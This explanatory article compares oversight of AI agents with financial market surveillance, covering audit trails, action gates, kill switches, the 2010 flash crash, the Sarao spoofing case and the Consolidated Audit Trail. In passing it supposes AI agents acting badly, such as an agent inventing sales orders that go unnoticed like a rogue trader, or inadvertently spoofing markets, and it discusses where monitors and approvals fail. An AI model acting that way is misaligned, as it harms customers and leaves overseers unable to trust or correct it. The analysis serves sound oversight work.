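# Overseeing AI agents at machine speed: lessons from financial market surveillance

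## Why fast automated systems are hard to oversee

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and process documents, and the agents often act faster than people can review their actions. Stock exchanges, brokers and regulators faced a similar problem when computers took over much of trading in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They responded with detailed records, automatic checks on orders, automatic halts and software that searches trading data for misconduct. Several writers now propose the same methods for AI agents. Others think the comparison only partly holds, because agents do far more varied things than trading programs.

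### Agents, orders and exchanges

Most current agents consist of a large language model and a program around it, called the harness, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through a tool (a "tool call"), observes the result and starts again.

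Trading in an electronic market is done through orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security, usually with a limit on the price. An exchange matches buyers with sellers and keeps unmatched orders in a list called an order book. Traders may cancel an order until it is matched. Most investors cannot send orders to an exchange themselves, so they go through a broker, a licensed firm that passes orders on and answers to the regulator for them. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to send, change or cancel orders, under rules that people wrote. Such algorithms now drive the vast majority of trades (Goehmann, 2025, *AI and the stock market*).

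Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares at $10.04 while the highest bid is $10.00. The trader places orders to buy 10,000 shares at $9.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and one of them pays $10.04 for the 100 shares. The first trader then cancels the orders for 10,000. Each order would look ordinary in isolation, so an investigator can find the offence only by comparing many records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists spoofing among the kinds of manipulation that an AI trading agent might commit inadvertently.

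### Recording, reconstructing and intervening

Oversight of fast systems involves three jobs, and they do not all need the same speed.

Recording means keeping an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what, detailed enough for an outsider to follow an action from start to finish. Recording has to happen at machine speed because inputs that aren't saved at the time may be impossible to recover. An order book can change many times a second, and a web page that an agent read at noon may have different text at one o'clock.

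Reconstruction means working out afterwards, from records, what happened, in what order and why. It can take investigators weeks. Much of the difficulty is linkage, which means joining records from different firms or systems that belong to the same order or task. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public interface. It had no reliable way to group separate requests into sessions, so it could judge each action only in isolation. With Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could follow whole tasks.

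Intervening means blocking or halting an action. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, and an action gate does the same for an agent's actions. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. A kill switch stops one system, or all of a firm's systems, at once. Markets also rely on surveillance alerts, which software raises for a person to investigate, so the response is only as fast as that person.

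An intervention has to be automatic mainly when nobody can undo the agent's action, such as sending a message to a customer, as opposed to writing a draft that an editor can still change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing agents' results afterwards is not enough, because such review misses many errors and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions before deployment. In *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), JPMorganChase likewise calls for controls that operate at the point of execution.

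People still have plenty of oversight work to do at a slower pace. Trading firms run oversight on several timescales at once, according to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), from circuit breakers that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly policy changes. Staff set the limits in advance and the software applies them.

### A simple model of harm

A rough formula shows where time matters:

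**irreversible harm ≈ rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)**

The rate counts only harmful actions that nobody can undo. Detection time runs from the first such action until a person or program notices the problem. Decision time runs from then until someone with authority orders a halt or a rule triggers one. Stopping time is how long the halt takes to work. The result is a number of actions, and multiplying it by the average loss per action gives the total loss in money.

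In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to email 10 delivery notices a minute. At 9:00 a fault in the customer database causes the agent to put a stranger's name and home address in every message. The first complaint reaches staff at 9:45. They need ten minutes to confirm the fault and find a manager who can suspend the service, and one more minute to withdraw the agent's access to the mail system. By then the agent has sent 10 × (45 + 10 + 1) = 560 of these messages. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

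| Arrangement | Detect (min) | Decide (min) | Stop (min) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wait for complaints | 45 | 10 | 1 | 560 |
| The same, with an instant kill switch | 45 | 10 | 0 | 550 |
| Software alerts staff after one minute | 1 | 10 | 1 | 120 |
| Software halts the agent after one minute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 560 messages, 450 go out before anyone detects the fault, and a perfect kill switch would prevent only ten. If software detected the fault within a minute, more messages would go out during the human decision than at any other stage. An action gate that checked each address against a separate, correct record of the order could prevent all 560, but only if somebody had foreseen this kind of fault.

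Ten actions a minute is fast for one agent but not for several. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents. On average, an agent made 10.8 tool calls in 4.3 minutes to complete a request, or about 2.5 a minute, so four such agents working at once would reach the rate in the example. Most tool calls do little lasting damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of those in its sample were irreversible, though it used Claude to classify them and could not see what customers' systems did afterwards. At that share, 560 ordinary actions would include four or five that nobody could undo. But a faulty agent may repeat the same harmful action, as the one in the example does, and then the 0.8% average is a poor guide to how many of its actions are irreversible.

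Problems often take a long time to detect, even where records exist. At the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, a researcher altered live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The firm settled charges with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for $90 million, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. For AI agents, *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. The formula sets no upper limit on the harm from an unmonitored agent.

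Asking a person to approve every action reduces a different part of the formula, the rate of actions, to what the reviewer can manage. This helps only if the reviewer reads the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and 13.6% rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, so reviewers with more at stake might do better. The gap is still wide enough to cast doubt on routine approval as a main safeguard.

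The formula treats the rate as constant, but the rate can rise when automated systems trigger each other, as trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010. The formula also fits a stream of small harms better than a single disastrous action. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database with one command, faster detection doesn't help, and only a check before the command runs could prevent the loss.

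### Who compares agents with automated trading

Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, compared AI agents to high-frequency trading in his May 2026 post *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*. High-frequency trading is automated trading in which firms compete on speed. According to a summary of the post in o16g's *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), Venables maps the controls on such trading onto fixed guardrails and automated risk management for agents. The summary advises engineers to borrow real-time limits, kill switches and audit trails.

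A bolder claim comes from the Substack writer ssavitt, in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, an undated essay. Both fields, ssavitt argues, have to prove after the event that an automated decision was proper, and the match between the two problems is "exact". The essay pairs four market mechanisms with counterparts for agents:

- Brokers document that they sought the best available terms for a customer. An agent's operator would record the inputs, instructions and alternatives behind each consequential action.
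- Brokers keep records in a form that protects them from later alteration. Operators would do the same, and keep enough to run the decision again.
- A clearing house stands between buyer and seller before a trade settles. A gate would stand between the agent and its action, and block the action unless a valid authorisation was on record.
- Market surveillance looks for abnormal trading patterns. Monitoring software would look for agents that depart from their usual behaviour.

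The financial parallels for records and surveillance are close, but the one for the gate is weaker. A clearing house steps in after buyer and seller have agreed a trade, so it does not decide which orders may enter the market. Brokers' pre-trade controls do that, but they work differently from ssavitt's gate. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, as *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes it, brokers must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous in price or size. Human judgement enters when the firm sets the thresholds. The essay criticises existing gates for agents because human judgement enters them in the same way, and it wants a record that a human authorised the specific action. Finance offers no precedent for that at high speed, and an agent that had to wait for such a record each time could act only as fast as its supervisor could approve its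 actions. The essay also argues that a company selling this infrastructure would hold a strong commercial position, which is a reason for some caution about its claim that nobody has built it yet.

*Useful Is Not Governable*, another undated Substack post, by meelod, starts with Knight Capital, the broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. It argues that fast automated systems need operational controls before they fail, but that a literal circuit breaker may be the wrong one. Depending on the agent, the right control might be a limit on its rate of action, narrower permissions, a way to reverse its changes, or a decision not to deploy it. Meelod takes from finance "a discipline of questions": what the system can do, where its hard limits lie, who owns those limits, and what happens to actions already under way when someone switches it off. This more cautious reading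 is also more defensible, though it leaves most of the design work undone.

Q McCallum, in an article that O'Reilly republished in March 2026, compares agents with rogue traders instead of trading algorithms. Nick Leeson hid losses at Barings Bank behind fraudulent trades for three years, until an earthquake in Japan moved the markets against him and the bank collapsed. McCallum points out that trading firms kept electronic records, but rogue traders found loopholes in the controls. An agent that invented sales orders could likewise go unnoticed until an outside event forced someone to check them. A circuit breaker would do little against either, because the quantities it measures might look normal.

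### Differences that could break the comparison

Trading orders have a standard format that names a security, a side (buy or sell), a quantity and usually a price, so a program can add up a firm's orders and compare the total with a limit. An agent's actions have no such common unit. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, clicking a field, typing text and pressing Enter always count as three actions, but they count as one batch if the agent sends them together and three if it sends them separately. A limit of ten "actions" a minute therefore means little until someone defines "action". Tool names may not help much either. Zhu and colleagues observed more than 80 distinct tools, but within each product three tools accounted for over 80% of the calls, and one of Claude Code's three was Bash, which can run almost any command on a computer.

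Orders also pass through a small number of exchanges, under licensed brokers whom a regulator can inspect and fine. Agents have no equivalent common point. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by how much shared governance they have. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can route all their actions through a single gate, much as a broker does with orders. Where several organisations share a platform, each depends on rules they have all agreed. The open internet has no central authority, and nobody can halt everything at once. The comparison with finance should therefore hold best inside a single firm.

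AI agent oversight and market surveillance already overlap at the broker Robinhood, which lets customers connect AI agents of their choice to special trading accounts, as LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports. The agent's last step is an ordinary order, so the controls on orders apply to it. But the order contains no record of the agent's earlier steps, such as reading a web page that contains false news.

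Harm is easier to measure in markets, where prices update continuously and losses appear in dollars. A wrongly refused welfare benefit, one of meelod's examples, may not trigger any limit. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), kill switches and rollbacks may also fail where agents take consequential and irreversible actions.

Speed is one respect in which AI agents are easier to oversee than conventional trading algorithms. Those algorithms decide and act within microseconds, and a one-second check would make many of them unprofitable. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) timed TradingAgents, an academic trading system built on language models, and found that it needed more than four minutes for one decision. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied averaged one tool call every 24 seconds, so a one-second check before each call would slow them by about 4%.

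## The 2010 flash crash and the effort to reconstruct it

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, briefly dropped more than 1,000 points, and nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared, according to Fortune (2016). Investigators eventually had very detailed records of the market where the fall began but still disagreed about its cause.

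### The afternoon of 6 May

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Buyer and seller agree now on a price for a later date, so an investor can use the contract to bet on the index or to protect a shareholding against a fall. Each E-mini is worth $50 times the index, about $55,000 that day, and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades like a share on many exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

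The times below come from the final report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the report.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Prices of E-minis and shares begin to fall steeply |
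| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 E-minis, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the CME pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its price before the fall |

Markets were already uneasy because of the European debt crisis. The seller, which researchers later identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 5,400 after a minute in which 60,000 were traded.

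This rule was safe only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but these firms hold positions only briefly, and they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only 200 more than they sold. Under the rule, that volume allowed the program to sell about 2,430 more contracts, so it could sell faster as the market got worse. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

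The CME's pause needed no human decision. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, and in a falling market one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software checked whether the waiting stop-loss orders would push the E-mini outside a band of six index points in either direction. If so, it stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new price by auction. The same mechanism had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

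No coordinated pause of this kind took effect on the stock exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts how shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent price probably came from a "stub quote", which a dealer posts to meet a duty to quote prices but sets at a level where it never expects to trade. Exchanges later cancelled the trades that were 60% or more off, but investors who had sold at smaller discounts kept their losses.

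### Five months to explain half an hour

Regulators were under pressure to explain the crash quickly. Five days afterwards, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* that "We don't know" was "simply not acceptable". According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff of the two agencies released preliminary findings on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and final findings on 30 September, almost five months after it.

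In their preliminary findings, CFTC and SEC staff explained why the work was slow. Even a few hours of trading involved thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. Trading took place in microseconds, but the process for creating, formatting and collecting the data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Staff also had to check the data before analysing it. At that stage they had six working hypotheses, including a shortage of buyers, chain reactions of stop-loss orders and differences between the exchanges' rules. They had found no evidence of a typing error or a computer attack, but could not completely rule out either.

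Regulators made faster progress on futures, where a single exchange held all the data. About 250 firms had processed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. The CFTC's staff examined the ten accounts with the largest positions on each side of the market. One of them had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and its sales averaged 9% of the volume. Staff had identified this account as the large seller within 12 days of the crash.

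The CME's records made this possible. Kirilenko and colleagues, who used the records for their own study, report that they listed each trade's buyer and seller accounts, price, quantity, time to the nearest second, and a number giving its order within that second. Nothing comparable existed for shares. The public record of trades in SPY alone came from eight exchanges and several kinds of off-exchange venue, and it did not name the traders. The SEC later ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail to close this gap.

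The final report attributed the crash to the large sell program in a market that was already short of buyers. Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, went further and concluded from the report that "there was no market manipulation".

### The case against Navinder Sarao

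In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities unsealed criminal and civil charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London. US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash, NDTV reported.

The charges concerned spoofing with an automated program. In June 2009 Sarao asked for help adding a "cancel if close" function to his trading software, according to emails quoted in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015). The finished program placed several large sell orders at once, a few price steps above the lowest existing offer. It moved the orders as the market moved, so other traders could see them but would rarely buy from them. On 4 May 2010, for example, the lowest offer was $1,172.50, and Sarao placed orders to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices from $1,173.25 to $1,174.00. His program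 changed each order about 152 times in 12 minutes, then cancelled all four without selling anything.

These orders looked unusual in the exchange's data. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), they averaged 504 contracts on 12 days that the regulator chose as examples, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. Sarao cancelled more than 99% of them without a trade, while other traders cancelled less than 49% of their orders of similar size.

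On the day of the crash he ran the program without a break from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., with orders for 3,000 contracts and later 3,600. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book, and when he cancelled them, they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. he also placed 135 other large sell orders by hand and cancelled 132 of them.

The government argued that Sarao's orders helped push the price down because many traders, and many of their programs, take a surplus of sell orders in the order book as a sign that the price will fall. Sarao's orders created such a surplus. In a sample from April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000 contracts while he was using the technique, compared with an imbalance of about 500 when he was not. An academic expert for the government also found that the E-mini price typically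 fell while his program was on and rebounded when it was turned off. This argument is compatible with the final report of 2010, which had named the imbalance between buyers and sellers as a cause. Prosecutors alleged only that Sarao contributed to that imbalance.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. He also admitted the allegations in the civil complaint as part of a proposed settlement, according to CFTC (2016). The court banned him from trading for life and ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in profits, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. His admissions are strong evidence of what he did and intended, but much weaker evidence of how other firms' programs responded, which he could not see. Because he settled, no trial tested that part of the case.

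Exchange staff had noticed Sarao before the crash. In March 2010 the CME told his broker that 1,613 error messages had appeared in five minutes, apparently because other traders were trying to trade with orders he had already cancelled. He apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do. The CME also sent him a letter about a different practice, cancelling orders before the market opened. The letter was coincidentally dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. Later that month he told his broker he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

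Every order Sarao sent to the CME carried a code that identified him, so missing records don't explain why the authorities took so long to charge him. The preliminary inquiry concentrated on accounts with large positions, and Sarao normally ended the day with none. His most suspicious orders never became trades, so a study of completed trades would not include them. The law firm Hagens Berman, which represented a whistleblower and stands to gain from the credit, says its client prompted the cases.

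### Doubts about Sarao's role

Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's theory on more detailed data than earlier academic studies had used. They bought the CME's record of every change to the ten best buying and ten best selling prices for the E-mini, timed to the millisecond. They also obtained SPY orders from Nasdaq and SPY trades from across the market. The data contained an unusual surplus of sell orders in the half-hour before the crash. The surplus was at price levels five to ten, while orders at the four levels nearest the market were fairly balanced. This fits Sarao's method of keeping his orders a few levels away from the market.

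To find out whether such distant orders move prices, they fitted an equation to 34 trading days:

**r(t) = β₀ + β₁ × d(t − 1) + error**

Here r(t) is the change in the E-mini's price over five seconds, and d(t − 1) is the number of contracts for sale minus the number that traders were bidding for in the previous five seconds, at chosen price levels. The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of the imbalance. They estimated an effect of −0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for an extra 2,400 contracts at levels four to seven, Sarao's typical amount. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. When they left 6 May out of the sample, the estimate was even smaller and no longer statistically significant.

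The comparison with 500 basis points is somewhat unfair to the government, because Sarao's orders stayed in the book for more than two hours. If the same small effect had built up every five seconds from 12:17 to 2:40, it would have totaled roughly 30 basis points. That is still less than a tenth of the 361 basis points the E-mini fell over those hours, and the steepest part of the crash came later. An average over 34 days may also understate the effect in a market with almost no buyers left.

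The timing also weakens the government's case. By the CFTC's own account, prices typically rebounded when Sarao cancelled his orders. But on 6 May, prices collapsed about a minute after he cancelled the main set at 2:40:12. This doesn't refute the case, because his other large orders continued until 2:45 and some buyers may already have left by then.

Aldrich and colleagues also point out that Sarao used his technique on many other days without a crash. The CFTC (2015) counted more than 400 such days. This makes it hard to argue that he could have foreseen the crash, but it doesn't show that he had no part in it, because his orders could have been harmless on most days but harmful alongside a $4.1 billion sale. The same objection applies to the sell program, since regulators noted in their preliminary findings that the seller and others had made hedging sales of similar size before.

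Aldrich and colleagues argue that the sell program and the day's unsettled conditions are enough to explain the crash. They illustrated this with a simulated market of two high-frequency traders and one agent representing everyone else. After the price moved two steps, the high-frequency traders traded in the same direction and passed the asset back and forth. When the third agent had 80% of the turns, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. When it had 50%, 53 crashed, and adding selling pressure like Waddell & Reed's raised that to 68. The simulation shows that a crash could happen without a spoofer, but not that the 2010 crash did, because the researchers had to invent the rule the high-frequency traders followed. They also accept that nobody can now rule out that some real programs watched the distant price levels and withdrew because of Sarao's orders.

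This evidence makes a strong case that Sarao manipulated the E-mini, but a much weaker one that he helped cause the crash.

### Late prices and a broken link between markets

The same researchers found a fault in the public price feed for SPY. Firms that traded SPY away from the exchanges had 90 seconds to report each trade. From 2:42:45 p.m. some of these reports arrived later and later, but nobody had to mark them as late until the delay reached 90 seconds, at 2:46:18. For about three and a half minutes the feed therefore mixed current prices with old, higher ones. That day, the highest and lowest prices reported within a quarter of a second differed by more than 50 cents 878 times. On each of the other 33 days in the sample, this happened at most once.

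Programs that checked their price data for errors might have stopped trading when these jumps appeared, removing buyers when the market most needed them. But the heavy trading may equally have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open because they did not know which feeds the programs used. They also had to estimate the delay by matching the late prices with earlier trades on Nasdaq. An agent's log that gives only one time per action could cause the same problem if actions were recorded long after they happened.

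Their data also cast some doubt on how much the five-second pause helped. The E-mini kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and turned upwards only when the late reports briefly stopped. The pause may have helped mainly by giving slow firms time to catch up. Before the pause, orders for SPY on Nasdaq had adjusted within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a change in the E-mini's price. Afterwards this link disappeared until about 2:55. Prices recovered soon after the pause, but it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

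The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the same link using order-book data taken every 25 milliseconds and Waddell & Reed's records. They estimated that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and returned at about 2:53:30. Without arbitrageurs, E-mini sellers lost access to buyers in the much larger market for shares. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that Waddell & Reed's program never sent orders for immediate sale at the best available price. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found from the firm's records that half of the program's orders were of this kind.

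Kirilenko and colleagues studied how high-frequency traders behaved during the crash. They used three ordinary days before it to identify accounts that bought and sold constantly without building up large positions. The combined holdings of these accounts never exceeded 6,000 contracts, even on 6 May, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency traders among them responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous days. Surveillance software that looks for departures from usual behaviour, the kind that ssavitt proposes for AI agents, might therefore have raised no alert about these firms, even though their usual behaviour was part of the problem.

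### What the order records left out

The best-established parts of the story are those where investigators knew the rule a program followed. They could explain why Waddell & Reed's program sold into a falling market because they knew it was set to sell 9% of recent volume without regard to price. They knew Sarao's rule from his emails. His orders alone could be read innocently, and he told regulators that he was "an old school point and click" trader whose orders were always available to trade. But prosecutors had the emails and a later broker's records, which noted the program behind each order. Over 99% of the layered orders in those records came from his automated program.

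The disputed parts depend on how everyone else's programs behaved, including whether they reacted to sell orders several steps from the market and whether they stopped when the price feed became erratic. Order records contain what each program sent and when, but not the condition that made it buy, sell or withdraw. Two programs with different rules can send identical orders for hours and then react differently to the same event. Aldrich and colleagues note that outside analysts had no access to the algorithms' specifications and could not reproduce the decisions of people trading by hand.

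No one could rerun the afternoon of 6 May without Sarao, or without the sell program, to see whether prices would still have collapsed. Saving an AI agent's instructions and inputs, as ssavitt proposes, would partly allow this for a single agent. Rerunning the whole market would have required the same material from every firm, and each program would have had to respond afresh to the others, because removing one trader's orders would have changed what the others did.

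## The Consolidated Audit Trail for US stock and options trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in US stocks and exchange-listed options. Regulators use it to follow an order across brokers and exchanges, from the customer who placed it to the trade or cancellation that ended it. The SEC proposed the rule requiring it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, according to the timeline on the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page. The industry finished building the system in 2024. By then it cost several times what the SEC had expected. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take it over.

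The CAT collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in stocks and options on all US markets, as FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* explains. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates brokers under SEC supervision. The CAT excludes futures, so even a complete CAT would not have covered the E-mini trading in which the flash crash began.

### Earlier records and why they did not fit together

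The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes several kinds of trading records that regulators had before the CAT. For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires printed on blue paper, known as "blue sheets". An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and is still in use. A regulator asks for trades in a certain security, and the broker returns the price, quantity and date of each trade, along with the customer's name and address. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they omit the cancelled orders that an investigator needs to prove spoofing.

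Two other systems did include orders. FINRA's predecessor had to build one for Nasdaq shares under a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and a group of options exchanges had to build another under a settlement in 2000. Each covered only part of the market, and regulators struggled to combine them.

The main difficulty was linking records from different sources. An investigator needs a field that appears in both sources and is detailed enough to identify a single order. Suppose a broker's file records times to the second, an exchange's file records them to the millisecond, and the two share no order numbers. If the broker's order was for 100 shares and the exchange handled 40 orders of that size in the same second, nobody can tell which one was the broker's. The files may also use different formats, and converting them introduces mistakes. The SEC noted that investigators sometimes had to match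 records by hand, which delayed their work.

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. In April 2020 it allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases, and in July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was complete.

### How the CAT follows one order

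Brokers and exchanges send the CAT a record each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or execute an order. For example, an investor asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A has no connection to the exchange, so it passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to the exchange. The exchange matches it with a seller's order.

| Milliseconds after 10:00:00 | Who reports | Event | Reporter's own ID | ID shared with the next or previous firm |
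|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order | A17 | – |
| 10 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A17 | R1 |
| 12 | Broker B | Receives it | B52 | R1 |
| 15 | Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | B52 | R2 |
| 16 | Exchange | Receives it | X88 | R2 |
| 17 | Exchange | Executes the trade | X88 | – |

Each record shares an ID with the next, though no single ID appears in all six. Broker A's two records both contain A17, Broker A and Broker B both report R1, and so on to the exchange. The CAT's software uses these shared IDs to link the six records and gives them all a common number, the CAT-Order-ID. The industry's plan calls this method a "daisy chain", according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The CAT-Order-ID also has to cover cases in which a broker splits one order into several or combines several customers'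 orders into one.

An advantage of this design is that no firm needs to know the whole route. Broker B doesn't have to know who the customer is, and Broker A doesn't have to know which exchange Broker B chose. Each reports only its own ID and the one it shares with its neighbour.

The chain breaks if a record is missing. Suppose Broker B forgets to report that it sent the order to the exchange. The CAT would then contain an order that appears to stop at Broker B and a purchase on the exchange that appears to have no customer. An investigator who searched for this investor's trades would not find the purchase. A mistyped R2 would have the same effect.

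Because both sides of each handover report it, the software can at least detect the gap. The exchange has reported an incoming R2 that no broker reported sending, so the CAT can request a correction. The FIA Principal Traders Group, an association of trading firms, called in comments quoted by the SEC for an end to "duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges". Ending the double reporting would save money, and an exchange's record of what it received may well be accurate enough by itself, but if only one firm reports a handover and makes a mistake, there may be no second report to check it against.

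### Clock synchronisation

A wrong time does less damage to the chain than a wrong ID. If Broker B's clock runs 40 milliseconds slow, Broker B records the order's arrival at 09:59:59.972, 28 milliseconds before the customer placed it. R1 still shows the correct sequence, because Broker B cannot have received the order before Broker A sent it.

Separate orders have no shared ID, so investigators can only compare their times. The permitted error therefore limits what they can find out.

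| Type of clock | US limit | EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 microseconds | 100 microseconds for the fastest, 1 millisecond for other electronic venues |
| High-frequency trading firms | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Manual or voice trading | 1 second | 1 second |

The CAT plan sets the US limits on clock error, and rules that took effect in January 2018 set the EU limits. The US limits allow a high-frequency trading firm's clock 500 times as much error as the EU limits do.

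Under the US limits, two brokers' clocks may be up to 100 milliseconds apart, if one is 50 fast and the other 50 slow. Suppose an investigator suspects that a program at Broker C learned of the investor's order in advance and bought the same shares first. According to the records, Broker C decided to trade 60 milliseconds before the order reached Broker A, but it may actually have decided as much as 40 milliseconds after. Even in 2010, trading programs could react to a price change within 8 milliseconds, so a chain of several reactions can occur within that margin. The exchanges' clocks are accurate enough to show which order reached a given exchange first, but an exchange doesn't record when a broker received an order or decided to trade.

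The SEC's November 2026 proposal would put the clock-error limits of 50 milliseconds and one second into a federal rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. Those logs would matter in an investigation because investigators can correct a 40-millisecond error afterwards only if they know about it.

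### When regulators receive the data

Deadlines are counted from the day of the trade, so T+1 is one trading day later. Exchanges and brokers must send their records by 8 a.m. Eastern time on T+1. The CAT then checks the records, returns errors to the firms and links the records it can. Regulators receive the corrected and linked version at 8 a.m. on T+5, according to the SEC's order of March 2026. If the invented order were placed at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the reports would be due 22 hours later, on Tuesday morning. The finished chain would be ready the following Monday, if there were no holiday in between.

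The plan originally required the CAT to give regulators a provisional chain by noon on T+1, though in practice the CAT delivered it by 9 p.m. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed this requirement to save money. In March 2026 it approved an amendment under which the CAT produces provisional chains only when the SEC asks for them, so regulators now usually wait until T+5 for linked data.

The CAT is a tool for reconstructing events and cannot block an order or halt a market. It may not receive the first record of an event until the next morning, when a crash like that of 2010 would have been over for most of a day. The CAT can still reduce harm from misconduct that continues for weeks or months. Sarao used his technique on more than 400 days. If a stock trader did the same, the CAT would contain a linked record of the first day within a week.

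The CAT should also shorten investigations, because regulators no longer have to collect and combine files from each exchange and broker. It helps less with the questions left open after the flash crash, because its records don't include the trading programs' rules either.

### Ten times more data than planned

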